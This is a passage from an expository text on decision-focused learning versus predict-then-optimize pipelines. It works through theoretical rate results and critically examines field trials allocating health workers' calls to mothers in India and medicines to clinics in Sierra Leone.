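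Some constraints are easy to add to a direct model. For example, orders can be kept from going negative by replacing any negative output with zero. Limits shared by several decisions are harder. Bertsimas and Kallus give the example of a portfolio whose shares must add up to 1. A linear rule required to meet this constraint in every past case soon has no freedom left to fit the data, and it may still break the constraint in a new case. Correcting each output afterwards ensures that the shares add up to 1, but including the correction in training usually makes training intractable. JD.com's model treats each product in each centre separately, so its orders can add up to more than a warehouse can hold.

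Weighting past cases can be slow because the optimizer has to search through the relevant ones for every new decision. Qi and colleagues judged the method too slow for their data, which included long daily sales histories. A single decision tree requires much less computation because a planner can work out the best decision for each group in advance.

A change in the selling price is harder for all three designs to handle because it also changes demand. Bertsimas and Kallus treat the price as part of the context, so that past cases with a similar price count for more. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both past prices and demand. For example, if managers used to raise prices before holidays and the records don't include holidays, higher prices will appear to increase demand.

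A model can also predict something in between a forecast and a decision. Su, Désir and Parmentier (2026) tried this in *Scalable Dynamic Pricing of Substitutable Products through Structure-Guided Policy Learning*, for an airline that sells seats on several flights between the same two cities. One of their models outputs the prices directly. The other predicts how much a seat on each flight is worth if the airline keeps it for a later customer, then adds a markup from a standard model of how customers choose. In small simulations, where they could calculate the best possible policy, both models came within 0.4% of its revenue on average. In larger ones, their approach raised revenue by an average of 12% over existing methods. Predicting seat values worked better when the simulated customers followed the standard choice model, and predicting prices directly worked better when the customers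 were a mix of types.

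## When ordinary accurate forecasts give better decisions

In the airline simulations, the better design depended on whether the assumed model of customers was right. The choice between decision-focused training and the two-stage pipeline likewise depends on whether the predictive model is right. If it is, training for accuracy usually reaches good decisions with less data. Training on decisions does at least as well when the model is wrong and there is enough data.

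### A straight line and a curved cost

Suppose one road always costs 1 and another costs $x^2$, where the feature $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. The driver should take the second road only when $x$ is below 1. The analyst forecasts its cost with a straight line, which can't follow the curve. With plenty of data, least squares gives the line

$$8x - 10.67$$

This line crosses 1 at about $x = 1.46$, so the driver wrongly takes the second road whenever $x$ is between 1 and 1.46. Averaged over all days, the decision loss is

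$$\frac18\int_1^{1.46}(x^2-1)\,dx \approx 0.03$$

The lowest possible average cost is 0.92, so the mistake adds about 3%. More data won't reduce it, because this is already the line with the smallest squared error.

Any rising line through (1, 1) switches decisions in the right place and loses nothing. The most accurate of them, $7.23x - 6.23$, has a mean squared error of 27.8, compared with 22.8 for the least-squares line.

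A wrong model can still lead to the right decisions. The least-squares line meets the curve at $x = 1.69$, where the cost is 2.86. If the fixed road cost 2.86 instead of 1, the same line would put the switch in the right place. The analyst could also add $x^2$ as a second feature, and least squares would then fit the curve perfectly.

### Why the decision loss needs more data

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives a simple example in which the model is right. In effect, a trader must either buy or sell one unit of something before learning its price, which can be negative, as electricity prices sometimes are. The price is a feature $x$, equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, plus random noise that averages zero. The trader should buy when $x$ is negative and sell when it is positive.

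The model forecasts a price of $x - \theta$, so the trader buys whenever $x$ is below $\theta$. The true value of $\theta$ is 0. If training gives 0.1 instead, the trader wrongly buys when $x$ is between 0 and 0.1. This happens 5% of the time, and each mistake costs 0.1 on average, so the excess loss is 0.005. In general the excess loss is $\theta^2/2$, because doubling $\theta$ doubles both the frequency of the mistakes and their average cost.

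Least squares estimates $\theta$ from all the observations, including those where $x$ is near 1 and the right trade is obvious. With 1,000 observations and a noise standard deviation of 1, the estimate is typically within about 0.03 of the true value.

Training on the decision loss picks the $\theta$ that would have given past trades the lowest total cost. The values $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 0.1$ lead to different trades only when $x$ is between 0 and 0.1, so only the observations in that range, about 50 of the 1,000, help to choose between them. The wrong $\theta$ raises the total cost of those 50 trades by about 5, but the noise in that total has a standard deviation of about 14, which is too large for training to choose reliably. When the choice is between $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 0.2$, the extra cost and the noise are both about 20. Training on the decision loss therefore locates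 the switch only to within roughly 0.2.

The same calculation gives the rate of learning. Over $n$ observations, the extra loss from a wrong $\theta$ grows as $n\theta^2$ and the noise as $\sqrt{n\theta}$. The two are equal when $\theta$ is proportional to $n^{-1/3}$, so the excess loss from decision-focused training shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$. For least squares it shrinks as $n^{-1}$. Hu and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048, and the fitted exponents were −0.669 for decision-focused training and −1.02 for least squares. To halve the excess loss, least squares needs twice as much data and decision-focused training about 2.8 times as much.

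Without noise, least squares finds $\theta$ exactly, but the decision loss is still the same for all values of $\theta$ between two neighbouring observations, because they all lead to the same past trades.

### How the rates depend on near-ties

Hu and colleagues extend the comparison to any problem with linear costs and a flat-sided feasible set, such as route-finding. The rates depend on how often the best two decisions are nearly tied. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their average costs in a given context. The assumption is that for some constant $k$ and every positive $\delta$,

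$$P(0 < \Delta \le \delta) \le (k\delta)^\alpha$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that near-ties are rarer. In the trading example, the chance of a gap smaller than $\delta$ is proportional to $\delta$, so $\alpha$ is 1. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds on the excess loss are:

| How rare near-ties are | Two-stage, squared error | Trained on the decision loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ (no restriction) | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
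| $\alpha = 1$ | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ |
| $\alpha = 2$ | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ |
| any $\alpha$ | $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$ | $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$ |

As the first row shows, earlier bounds, such as the one by El Balghiti and colleagues, gave no reason to prefer either method because they cover the worst possible near-ties, whereas any particular problem usually has some limit on them.

These results require the model to be able to represent the true average costs. The two-stage bound also requires that a model with a small average error has a small error in almost every context, which generally holds for linear models and trees. The bound for decision-focused training requires exact ties to have zero probability.

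Both columns are upper bounds, so they don't by themselves prove that decision-focused training is slower. Hu and colleagues also show that no method can beat the slower rate in the worst case if we assume only that its candidates include the best decision rule. But the cost model may be wrong in that worst case, so the theorem doesn't rule out faster learning from the decision loss when the cost model is right. Still, the trading simulation closely matches the predicted gap.

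Minimising the exact decision loss is impractical on a realistic network, so Hu and colleagues used SPO+ for their test on the 5×5 grid. The true average costs were fifth-degree polynomials of five features, and the training sets had 50 to 1,000 observations. They trained three models with squared error and with SPO+:

- A linear model with exactly the right 31 polynomial terms made better decisions when trained with squared error.
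- A linear model with only the five original features did better with SPO+, though its decisions could still be poor.
- A kernel model, which can fit many shapes of curve, did better with squared error. Its decisions were only slightly worse than those of the correct polynomial model.

The kernel result matters most in practice, because an analyst rarely knows the right 31 terms but can easily use a flexible model. However, the comparison may be somewhat unfair to SPO+, because Hu and colleagues used an approximate method to train its kernel model on more than 500 observations, where exact training took too much computation.

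### Smooth costs and maximum likelihood

Stock orders need a different argument, because a small forecast error changes the order slightly instead of switching it to another option. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) provides one for smooth problems.

Let $\theta_0$ be the true value of the model's parameter and $\hat\theta$ the estimate. The average cost is lowest when the estimate is exactly right, so its slope there is zero. For small errors, what remains is the curvature $H$:

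$$\text{excess loss} \approx \tfrac12 H(\hat\theta - \theta_0)^2$$

Both training methods have the same $H$, because they use the same model and optimizer. They differ only in how far $\hat\theta$ tends to be from $\theta_0$. The two-stage pipeline uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter that makes the observed data most probable. For normal errors of constant size, this is the same as least squares. Maximum likelihood has the smallest possible variance in large samples, by a classical result called the Cramér–Rao bound, so the two-stage pipeline has the lower average excess loss. In the large-sample limit, its chance of exceeding any given loss is also never higher than the other method's.

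For example, suppose the newspaper seller's demand is normal with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 10. With shortage and surplus costs of 3 and 1, as before, the best order is still the 75% quantile, which is 6.7 above the mean. Maximum likelihood estimates the mean by averaging past demand, and the resulting order has a variance of $100/n$. Training on cost chooses the mean that would have made past orders cheapest, which puts the order at the 75% quantile of past demand. That quantile has a variance of about $186/n$, so the seller needs 86% more data for equally good orders. Training on cost again discards information, because the slope of the cost depends on whether demand was above or below the order, but not on how far.

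Both losses shrink as $1/n$, unlike in the trading example, so the two-stage pipeline's advantage is a constant factor that doesn't grow with more data.

Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated a seller with five products whose average demands all depend on one unknown parameter. They compared the two-stage pipeline and decision-focused training with sample average approximation, which uses no demand model and picks the orders that would have been cheapest in the past. With 10 to 50 observations, the two-stage pipeline had the lowest loss, decision-focused training came second and sample average approximation was worst. When the model used the wrong standard deviations, the order reversed. The two model-based methods showed the same reversal when the researchers added a capacity limit or made demand depend on context.

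The theorem requires a smooth problem, enough data and a model in which different parameter values lead to different decisions. Many neural networks don't meet the last condition, because different parameter values can give identical outputs. Elmachtoub and colleagues also warn that a correct model may have so many parameters that a smaller, slightly wrong model does better with limited data.

### Slightly wrong models

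Few models are exactly right, so a planner needs to know how wrong a model has to be before decision-focused training does better. Suppose the newspaper seller still assumes a standard deviation of 10, but the true figure is higher. The two-stage order then stays too low however much data the seller collects. The order trained on cost still approaches the right quantile, but with more noise. Setting the two-stage order's fixed error against its lower variance gives the point where the methods are equal:

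| True standard deviation | Lasting error in the two-stage order | Observations before training on cost is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0.34 papers | about 830 |
| 11 | 0.67 papers | about 230 |
| 12 | 1.35 papers | about 70 |

The lasting error also costs little. Even with a true standard deviation of 12, it adds only about 0.6% to the lowest achievable cost.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) generalises this comparison by considering how large the model's error is relative to sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If the model's error is much smaller than the noise, the two-stage pipeline is best and sample average approximation is worst. If it is much larger, the order reverses. If the two are similar, the two-stage pipeline has the lowest variance but the largest lasting error, sample average approximation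 has the highest variance but the smallest lasting error, and decision-focused training is in between on both.

No method is always best in that middle range, but decision-focused training had the lowest loss there in the newsvendor simulations. For the newspaper seller, with one product and one parameter, it gives the same order as sample average approximation, so it offers no such compromise. With several products that share a parameter, it can combine information across them.

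The form of the model's error matters as well as its size. In an example from Lan and colleagues, the model assumes a normal distribution, but the true distribution is slightly tilted to one side. The model can't match the tilt exactly, but a small tilt has almost the same effect as a shift in the mean, which the model can represent. Maximum likelihood fitting shifts the mean to match, and the remaining effect on decisions is negligible compared with sampling noise.

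*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, by Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), divides the excess loss into a constant, a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and a term that shrinks as $1/n$. The constant is the loss from a wrong model that remains however much data there is, such as the 0.03 in the curved-cost example. Decision-focused training is never worse on the constant or the $1/\sqrt n$ term, which the paper calls a "universal double benefit".

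The same example explains the second term. Least squares puts the switch near 1.46, where a small shift changes the loss in proportion to the shift, whereas a small shift near the correct switch at 1 barely changes the loss. The fluctuations around 1.46 average out to zero, so they make the two-stage result less predictable but no worse on average.

When the model is right, the first two terms are zero for both methods, leaving only the $1/n$ term, where the two-stage pipeline has its advantage. The two-stage pipeline can therefore make better decisions overall even if the "universal" benefit holds.

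### What a practitioner can check

The first check is whether the forecasts are consistently too high or too low near the point where the decision changes. In the curved-cost example, the line's forecasts are too low on every day with $x$ between 1 and 1.46, which a plot of the errors would show. Adding features or using a more flexible model may then remove the problem without decision-focused training. Improving the forecasts this way is easiest when costs are linear and only the averages matter. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on decisions may be more practical when costs are curved, because a whole distribution is harder to learn than an average.

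It also helps to train the two-stage model on increasing amounts of data and measure the quality of its decisions on held-out data. If the decisions are still improving, sampling noise is probably the main problem, and a method that discards information may make it worse. If they have stopped improving, either the model is wrong or the decisions can't be improved further. Trying a more flexible model or a decision-trained one can help tell which.

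Liu recommends collecting observations near the switching point, because those far from it mostly improve accuracy where the decision is already clear. The same idea can improve ordinary regression. In the curved-cost example, the first fit puts the switching point at 1.46, so the analyst could refit the line using only days with $x$ below 2. The new line, $2x - 0.67$, puts the switching point at 0.83 and cuts the decision loss from 0.030 to 0.003.

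Finally, a planner can estimate how much a misplaced switch costs. For a single switching point, the average loss is roughly

$$\tfrac12 \times \text{density} \times \text{slope} \times (\text{error in the switching point})^2$$

The density is the share of cases per unit of $x$ near the switch, and the slope is how fast the cost difference between the two options grows with distance from the switch. In the curved-cost example, the density is 1/8, the slope is 2, and the switch is off by 0.46. The formula gives a loss of 0.026, close to the exact loss of 0.030. Halving the error in the switching point would remove about three-quarters of the loss, so if the switch is already nearly right, there is little loss left for decision-focused training to remove.

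## Allocating health workers' calls and medicines

Most of the evidence on decision-focused learning so far comes from simulations and reconstructions of past decisions. Some of the few field trials have been in public health, where planners had to allocate scarce phone calls from health workers in India and scarce medicines in Sierra Leone. Planners get only partial feedback in both cases. They learn what a woman did after a call but not what she would have done without it, and a clinic's records show the medicine it handed out but not the patients it turned away.

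### Which mothers to call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs mMitra, a programme that phones pregnant women and new mothers with recorded health messages until the child is a year old. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many lose interest, and 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can persuade some of them to return with a personal call, but can phone only a small share of the women each week.

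Since April 2022, a system called SAHELI (Hindi for "female friend") has drawn up the weekly list of women to call. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment*, a chapter on the five-year project, that it has served more than 350,000 mothers.

SAHELI treats the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and "restless" means that a machine's state can change even when nobody plays it. Each woman is an arm with two states. She is engaging if she listened to at least one message that week for more than 30 seconds, and not engaging otherwise. The staff can make at most $K$ calls a week. Each woman has four probabilities of engaging next week, one for each combination of her current state and whether she gets a call. The aim is to get as many engaging weeks as possible across all the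 women.

Computing the exact best schedule is infeasible because 3,000 women can be in $2^{3000}$ combinations of states. The usual shortcut is the Whittle index, which scores each woman separately. Suppose the planner received a reward for every week they didn't call a given woman. Her index is the reward at which calling and not calling her would be equally good, so a high index means that a call is very valuable. Each week the planner calls the $K$ women with the highest indices.

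For a woman who has stopped listening, let $p_N$ be her chance of engaging next week without a call and $q_N$ her chance with one. Let $p_E$ be the chance that she would carry on listening, without a call, if she were already engaging. As long as a call does less for women who are already listening, the definition works out to

$$W = \frac{\gamma\,(q_N - p_N)}{1 - \gamma\,(p_E - p_N)}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. The top line is how much the call raises her chance of coming back. Dividing by the bottom line multiplies this by the number of extra weeks of listening that coming back would bring. Three invented women, with $\gamma$ taken as 1, show how the two parts combine:

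| Woman | Returns without a call | Returns with a call | Carries on once engaging | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 90% | 1.0 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 50% | 0.38 |
| C | 5% | 10% | 60% | 0.11 |

A call is more likely to work on B than on A, but B soon stops listening again, while bringing A back adds five weeks of listening. C comes last despite needing help at least as much as the others.

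### Training on an estimate of engagement

Nobody knows the four probabilities for a new woman, so a neural network predicts them from what she reported at registration, such as her age, income, education, language and stage of pregnancy. The two-stage version trains the network by maximum likelihood. Past records contain few calls, so the fit depends mostly on how women behave without one, even though the index depends heavily on the difference a call makes.

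Decision-focused training uses the same network but aims for the most engagement from the resulting calls. Partial feedback makes this harder to calculate than the loss for a route. Off-policy evaluation gets round this by estimating how well a new policy would have done from data collected under an old one. Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Learning MDPs from Features*, had already used such an estimate as a training objective, in simulations of tuberculosis treatment and of rangers searching for snares. Their estimate is a weighted average of past results:

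$$V(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \frac{\sum_i \rho_{it}\, r_{it}}{\sum_i \rho_{it}}, \qquad \rho_{it} = \prod_{t' \le t} \frac{\pi(a_{it'} \mid s_{it'})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{it'} \mid s_{it'})}$$

Here $r_{it}$ is the result in record $i$ at time $t$, which for ARMMAN is whether the woman was engaging that week. The weight $\rho_{it}$ compares how likely the new and old policies were to take the actions in the record.

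Suppose the old schedule called 100 of 1,000 women at random, and the new policy would select 100 women to call. About 10 women are on both lists. Each had a one-in-ten chance of being called under the old schedule, so each gets a weight of 10. About 810 are on neither list and get a weight of 1.1. The other 180 were treated differently from how the new policy would treat them, so the estimate leaves them out. All of the estimate's information about the effect of the new policy's calls therefore comes from about 10 women.

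The problem grows each week because the weights multiply. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i \rho_i)^2 / \sum_i \rho_i^2$, is a common measure of how much data is really in use. In this example it is 500 after one week and halves with each further week, falling to about 8 after seven weeks. Wang and colleagues' 2021 method subtracts a penalty that grows as the effective sample size shrinks, which discourages policies that can't be assessed from the old data.

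Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, applied the idea to ARMMAN's problem. The gradient has to pass from the estimate back through the policy $\pi$, the indices $W$ and the predicted probabilities $P$ to the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$\frac{dV}{d\theta} = \frac{dV}{d\pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dW}\cdot\frac{dW}{dP}\cdot\frac{dP}{d\theta}$$

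Two of these links have no usable gradient as they stand. The list of the top $K$ women changes in jumps, so during training they replace it with a soft version, in which a woman near the cut-off has some probability of getting a call. The other link is the index, which software usually finds by repeated search. The index it finds satisfies a small set of linear equations in the predicted probabilities (three equations for a woman with two states), so they differentiate those equations instead, much as Donti and colleagues did with the optimality conditions for generators. Raising $q_N$ by one percentage point raises the index by 0.05 for woman A but by only 0.0125 for woman B.

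The computation grows in proportion to the number of women. Earlier decision-focused methods for sequential problems were about 100 times slower with 20 arms and could not run with 30.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on ARMMAN's records of women who had received calls in a fixed rotation. They split the women into groups of 639, with 18 calls a week for each group over seven weeks. The two-stage network predicted the women's behaviour better, but its 126 calls led to only about 15 extra messages heard, no more than calling at random. The decision-trained network's calls led to about 50. These figures are the same kind of estimate that training had maximised, though for women outside the training data. The decision-trained network also did better in a separate simulation built from the records.

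The network still outputs probabilities, but this objective scores them only by the calls they lead to, as in training a policy.

### The engagement trials

In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2022) ran the first trial, which tested the two-stage system with 23,003 women over seven weeks. One group got calls allocated by the Whittle index, another got calls in rotation, and a third got none. The outcome was the number of engagement drops. A woman who was engaging at the start added one drop for every later week in which she wasn't, and a woman who wasn't engaging at the start subtracted one for every later week in which she was.

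Calls chosen by the index cut total drops by 32% compared with no calls (p = 0.044). Calls in rotation cut them by 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.74). The index group had 28% fewer drops than the rotation group, but this difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.098). The trial is fair evidence that calls chosen by the index help, but weaker evidence that they help more than calls in rotation.

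The second trial compared the two training methods directly. Verma, Mate and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Case Study* that, to their knowledge, it was the first real-world study of decision-focused learning. They split 9,000 women into three groups of 3,000 with similar backgrounds and starting engagement. The decision-trained model selected which women to call in one group, the two-stage model did so in another, and the third group got no calls. Both models used the same network design and the same index, and each selected 300 women a week for six weeks. The researchers followed all three groups for four more weeks.

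| Group | Drops prevented | Share of the 1,765 drops without calls | p-value against no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 0.024 |
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% | 0.48 |

Both counts are relative to the group without calls, so the two training methods differ by 379 drops. One sentence in the 2026 chapter can be read as giving 560 as that difference, but this is inconsistent with the percentages beside it. Each method used 1,800 calls, which works out to about 0.31 extra weeks of listening per call with the decision-trained model and 0.10 with the two-stage model.

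The trial favours decision-focused training over two-stage training, but the difference could be due to chance. Only the decision-focused result has a p-value below 0.05, but showing that one method works better than the other requires a test of the gap between them. The regression estimates are 0.19 drops prevented per woman for decision-focused training and 0.06 for two-stage training, and the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.084 for each. If the standard error for the gap is similar, the gap's p-value is roughly 0.13.

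The two-stage method's results also differed a good deal between the trials, with its calls preventing 32% of drops in the first and 10% in the second. The decision-trained model's 31% is therefore no better than the older method had already achieved with other women. The number of calls and the women's habits may explain some of the difference between the trials, and chance could explain a lot of it.

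Verma and colleagues also compared women's listening in the two weeks before and after a call. Women selected by the decision-trained model listened to an average of 17 more seconds of a message after the call, compared with 7 more for those selected by the two-stage model, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because one model may tend to select women who listened unusually little in the two weeks before, and their listening would partly recover even without a call.

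Another problem with the p-values is that standard tests treat the women's results as independent. They are not, because with only 300 calls a week, whether one woman gets a call depends on who else is in her group. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, developed a valid test and reanalysed the trial. They compared the women a model called with the women in the no-call group whom it would have called. This leaves out the 1,200 women in each group who were never due a call and add only noise.

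Over all 1,800 women called, the 95% confidence interval for the decision-trained model begins at about zero, so even its advantage over no calls is borderline. The effect is much clearer for women called early, and is positive and statistically significant whether the analysis counts calls from only the first week or from the first five. This makes sense, because staff called the highest-ranked women first and had phoned 60% of the group by the sixth week. After adjustment for the women's characteristics, the two-stage model's earliest calls also had a significant effect. Following the women for 25 weeks instead of 10 gave larger estimates, so the effect seems to last.

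### Less accurate, except near the top

Verma and colleagues then used each woman's behaviour during the trial to estimate her true probabilities and true index, and compared these with the predicted ones.

| Measure | Decision-focused | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities, all women | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Average error, women with the highest true indices | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Share of the model's top women who belonged there | 41% | 22% |
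| Rank correlation with the true index, top women | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The decision-trained model is about a quarter less accurate overall but slightly more accurate for the women who should get calls, as Wilder and colleagues' argument predicts. The distribution of predicted indices has one peak for the two-stage model and two for the decision-trained model, as if the latter were sorting women into a group to call and a group not to call.

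The "true" values are rough, since no woman had more than one call and a single week shows little about how she responds. Judged by those values, most of the women at the top of either model's list didn't belong there, which shows how hard the task is. As in the advertising simulation, the decision-trained model is more useful for ranking than for forecasting totals, such as how many women will stop listening next month.

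### From listening to health

Listening to messages matters only if it changes what mothers know or do. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, with 34,453 women who joined the programme in the last three months of 2023. They randomly divided each month's intake into a group eligible for calls and a group without calls, and used the decision-trained model to choose whom to call. They also ran the model on the group without calls to find the women it would have chosen. Interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in later phoned the chosen women from both groups and asked them health questions. The 2026 chapter reports 1,554 completed interviews.

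Listening fell by 8.5% among the women without calls and rose by 3.6% among those with them. For the first two months' intakes, Dasgupta and colleagues highlight three answers:

| Answer | Without calls | With calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

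They describe all three results as statistically significant, but the result for iron doesn't meet the usual threshold. They take the third as a sign that mothers know their baby's weight. The scoring doesn't fit that reading, because it counts an answer as correct if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kg, the usual cut-off for low birth weight. A separate question asked whether the mother knew the weight, and 99% of each group said yes. So the third result may reflect healthier babies, which would matter more, or a difference between the groups that the calls didn't cause.

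The findings are tentative. The two intakes have results for 22 questions, and with that many, about one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance. None of the three results below 0.05 survives a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The third intake, which included more than a third of all the women, showed no significant difference, and Dasgupta and colleagues attribute this to its members already listening more.

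The two groups were also selected differently. The staff tried to call 4,495 women, and the survey covers only the roughly three-quarters who answered. Women in the comparison group didn't have to answer a call to be included, so the group includes some who would have ignored one. Dasgupta and colleagues matched women with nearly equal Whittle indices, but the index doesn't measure how likely someone is to answer the phone.

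The survey's main limitation is that it only compares calls with no calls. It has no group whose calls were chosen by a two-stage model, so it can't show whether decision-focused training helped the women's health.

### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone provides free medicines, most of them donated, to pregnant women and young children, and distributes the medicines to clinics once a quarter. Officials estimated that clinics did not receive about 42% of what they requested. Some of this shortage came from poor distribution, since some clinics had stock to spare while others ran out. The national supply agency relied mainly on an Excel tool that forecast demand from the average of the past three months, which misses seasonal changes in demand from diseases such as malaria.

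Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, replaced it with a forecasting model and an optimizer. For each medicine, the optimizer divides a total stock $b$ among the clinics to

$$\text{minimise } \; \mathbb{E}\sum_n \max(\Xi_n - a_n - s_n,\, 0) \quad \text{subject to } \sum_n a_n \le b,\;\; a_n \ge 0$$

where $\Xi_n$ is the uncertain demand at clinic $n$, $s_n$ the stock it already has and $a_n$ the amount it gets. The sum is the unmet demand, in units of medicine.

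The forecasts come from a random forest trained on data from all the clinics together, because each clinic had at most 37 monthly figures for each medicine. Chung and colleagues leave out the months in which a clinic ran out of a medicine, because its records then understate demand. Leaving them out could bias the forecasts against clinics that often run out, so they add artificial records in which demand is proportional to the number of women and children living nearby, estimated from census and satellite data. Clinics with few reliable records therefore get forecasts closer to this population-based estimate.

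The decision-focused part is a set of weights on the training records. Suppose two clinics with empty shelves share 100 units. The forecasts are 60 and 40, so they receive those amounts, but actual demand is 80 and 20. Raising the first forecast by 2 moves one unit to the first clinic and reduces unmet demand by 1, while raising both forecasts by 10 leaves the allocation unchanged. The effect of a forecast error on unmet demand therefore depends on which clinics are short compared with the rest. Chung and colleagues use this to derive an approximate weight, which is larger for clinics likely to run short. They train an ordinary forest, use it to allocate the stock, see which clinics would run short, and train again with more weight on those clinics.

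This weighting is close to the simpler remedy that Donti and colleagues tried for generators. It only loosely approximates the decision loss, because it ignores the direction of each error and, to save time, uses squared error instead of absolute error. But it works with any model that accepts weighted records, and it still forecasts demand in units that a pharmacist can check. The forecasts may be somewhat high. For example, if demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150 and months with demand of 150 count double, the forecast is 117 instead of 100.

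*Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (2022), an earlier paper on the same project, had tested the approach on historical data for eight medicines at 1,040 facilities, with unmet demand as the decision loss. Before the rollout, Chung and colleagues ran a similar test of the full system, with stock set at a low level. Its allocations left 98% less unmet demand than the Excel tool's, 27% less than sharing stock by population, and 5% less than the same system without the weights. If the Excel tool's unmet demand is set to 100, sharing by population left about 2.7, the unweighted system 2.1 and the weighted one 2.0, so nearly all of the improvement over the Excel tool was possible without training on decisions. A more elaborate decision-focused forest left about 25 on the same scale, probably because it had to treat each clinic as a separate problem and couldn't learn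 across them.

In May 2023, the government introduced the system in 5 of the country's 16 districts, chosen at random. It first supplied the other 11 districts in the usual way, then used the system to divide the remaining stock among those 5. Local planners could overrule the system's recommendations but mostly followed them.

No one records unmet demand, so Chung and colleagues measured consumption, the amount of medicine patients received. Consumption and unmet demand add up to total demand, provided that clinics don't give medicine to people who don't need it. They compared 312 facilities in the five districts with a weighted mix of 746 facilities elsewhere, choosing the weights so that consumption in the two groups had moved in parallel before the rollout. Consumption in the five districts was 19% higher than this comparison predicts, with a p-value of about 0.01. A comparison of clinics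 on either side of district borders gave an increase of 21%, and a comparison with medicines that the agency continued to allocate by existing methods gave 18%. The country has since adopted the system nationwide, at a server cost of $30 a month.

The agreement between these checks is reassuring, but the analysis has over a thousand facilities and only 16 randomised districts. An event that affected one or two of the five districts, such as a delivery problem or an outbreak, could shift the result by more than the p-value suggests. The gain is also far smaller than the historical test implied. If 42% of demand had been going unmet, a 19% rise in consumption would remove about a quarter of it, not 98%. (Requests aren't the same as demand, so this is only a rough guide.)

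### What each trial compares

| Trial | Comparison | Result | What differs between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 23,003 women | two-stage calls against calls in rotation | 28% fewer drops, p = 0.098 | how women are chosen |
| India, 9,000 women | decision-focused against two-stage calls | 379 fewer drops, p roughly 0.13 | the training objective |
| India, health survey | decision-focused calls against no calls | gains on a few of 22 questions | whether women get a call |
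| Sierra Leone, 16 districts | new system against the Excel tool | 19% more medicine used, p about 0.01 | forecasts, data cleaning, optimizer and weights |

The evidence is weaker for decision-focused training itself than for a whole system that uses it. The firmest result, from Sierra Leone, compares a whole new system with a spreadsheet, and the historical test suggests that the decision-focused weights contributed little to the improvement. Only the trial with 9,000 women changed just the training objective. It suggests a sizeable benefit, but confirming this would require another trial with more women, or with calls for only the top few per cent.

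The two cases also differ in how much decision-focused training could improve the decisions. In Sierra Leone, the random forest could already forecast demand well enough to remove most of the avoidable shortage. In India, it is hard to predict how a woman will respond to a call from a few facts on a registration form. The model is therefore bound to make large errors, and it matters more which women's responses it gets wrong.

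### Who gets passed over

Both systems maximise a total, so they send help where it does the most good. In the table of three women, C therefore comes last. She has stopped listening and is unlikely to start again, and a call would probably not change that, perhaps because her phone belongs to her husband or the signal is poor. A planner who cared most about the worst-off might call her first.

This follows from the goal of maximising total engagement, which a two-stage system also has. Decision-focused training can add to the problem through its errors. Small changes in the predictions for women far below the cut-off hardly affect the soft version of the top-$K$ list, so these women's records have little influence on training. If the model wrongly places a group of women well below the cut-off, training does little to correct the mistake. Because the predictions rest on registration details,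 the system tends to pass over women with similar details together. The rule that each woman gets only one call reduces this problem, since every week's calls have to go to new women.

In their test on past records, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in income between the women each model chose, and 94% of the women chosen by either model were below the poverty line. Only 2.8% of the women chosen by the decision-trained model had already given birth, compared with 13% for the two-stage model. Choosing fewer of them may be a good use of calls if new mothers respond less to calls, but women with a newborn, for whom the messages on infant care are most urgent, would rarely hear from a health worker.

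In Sierra Leone, a unit of unmet demand counts the same at every facility. Consumption rose by 36% at hospitals and larger health centres, and by 10%, which was not statistically significant, at the small health posts that make up about 80% of the facilities. The agency wanted to favour larger facilities, because patients rely on them and small posts are sometimes closed. Chung and colleagues also report encouraging rises of 19% at rural clinics and 32% at previously under-served ones, though "under-served" here means having run out of something at least once since 2020, which is true of about three-quarters of the facilities.

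A planner who disagrees with these priorities can change them in the optimizer, for instance by reserving 50 calls a week for new mothers or setting a minimum delivery for every health post. A model trained on the old objective would then need retraining, as it would if the penalty for a shortage changed. Retraining matters more here because the model has learned least about the people the old objective left out.

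## Picking stocks: what happens to the forecasts themselves

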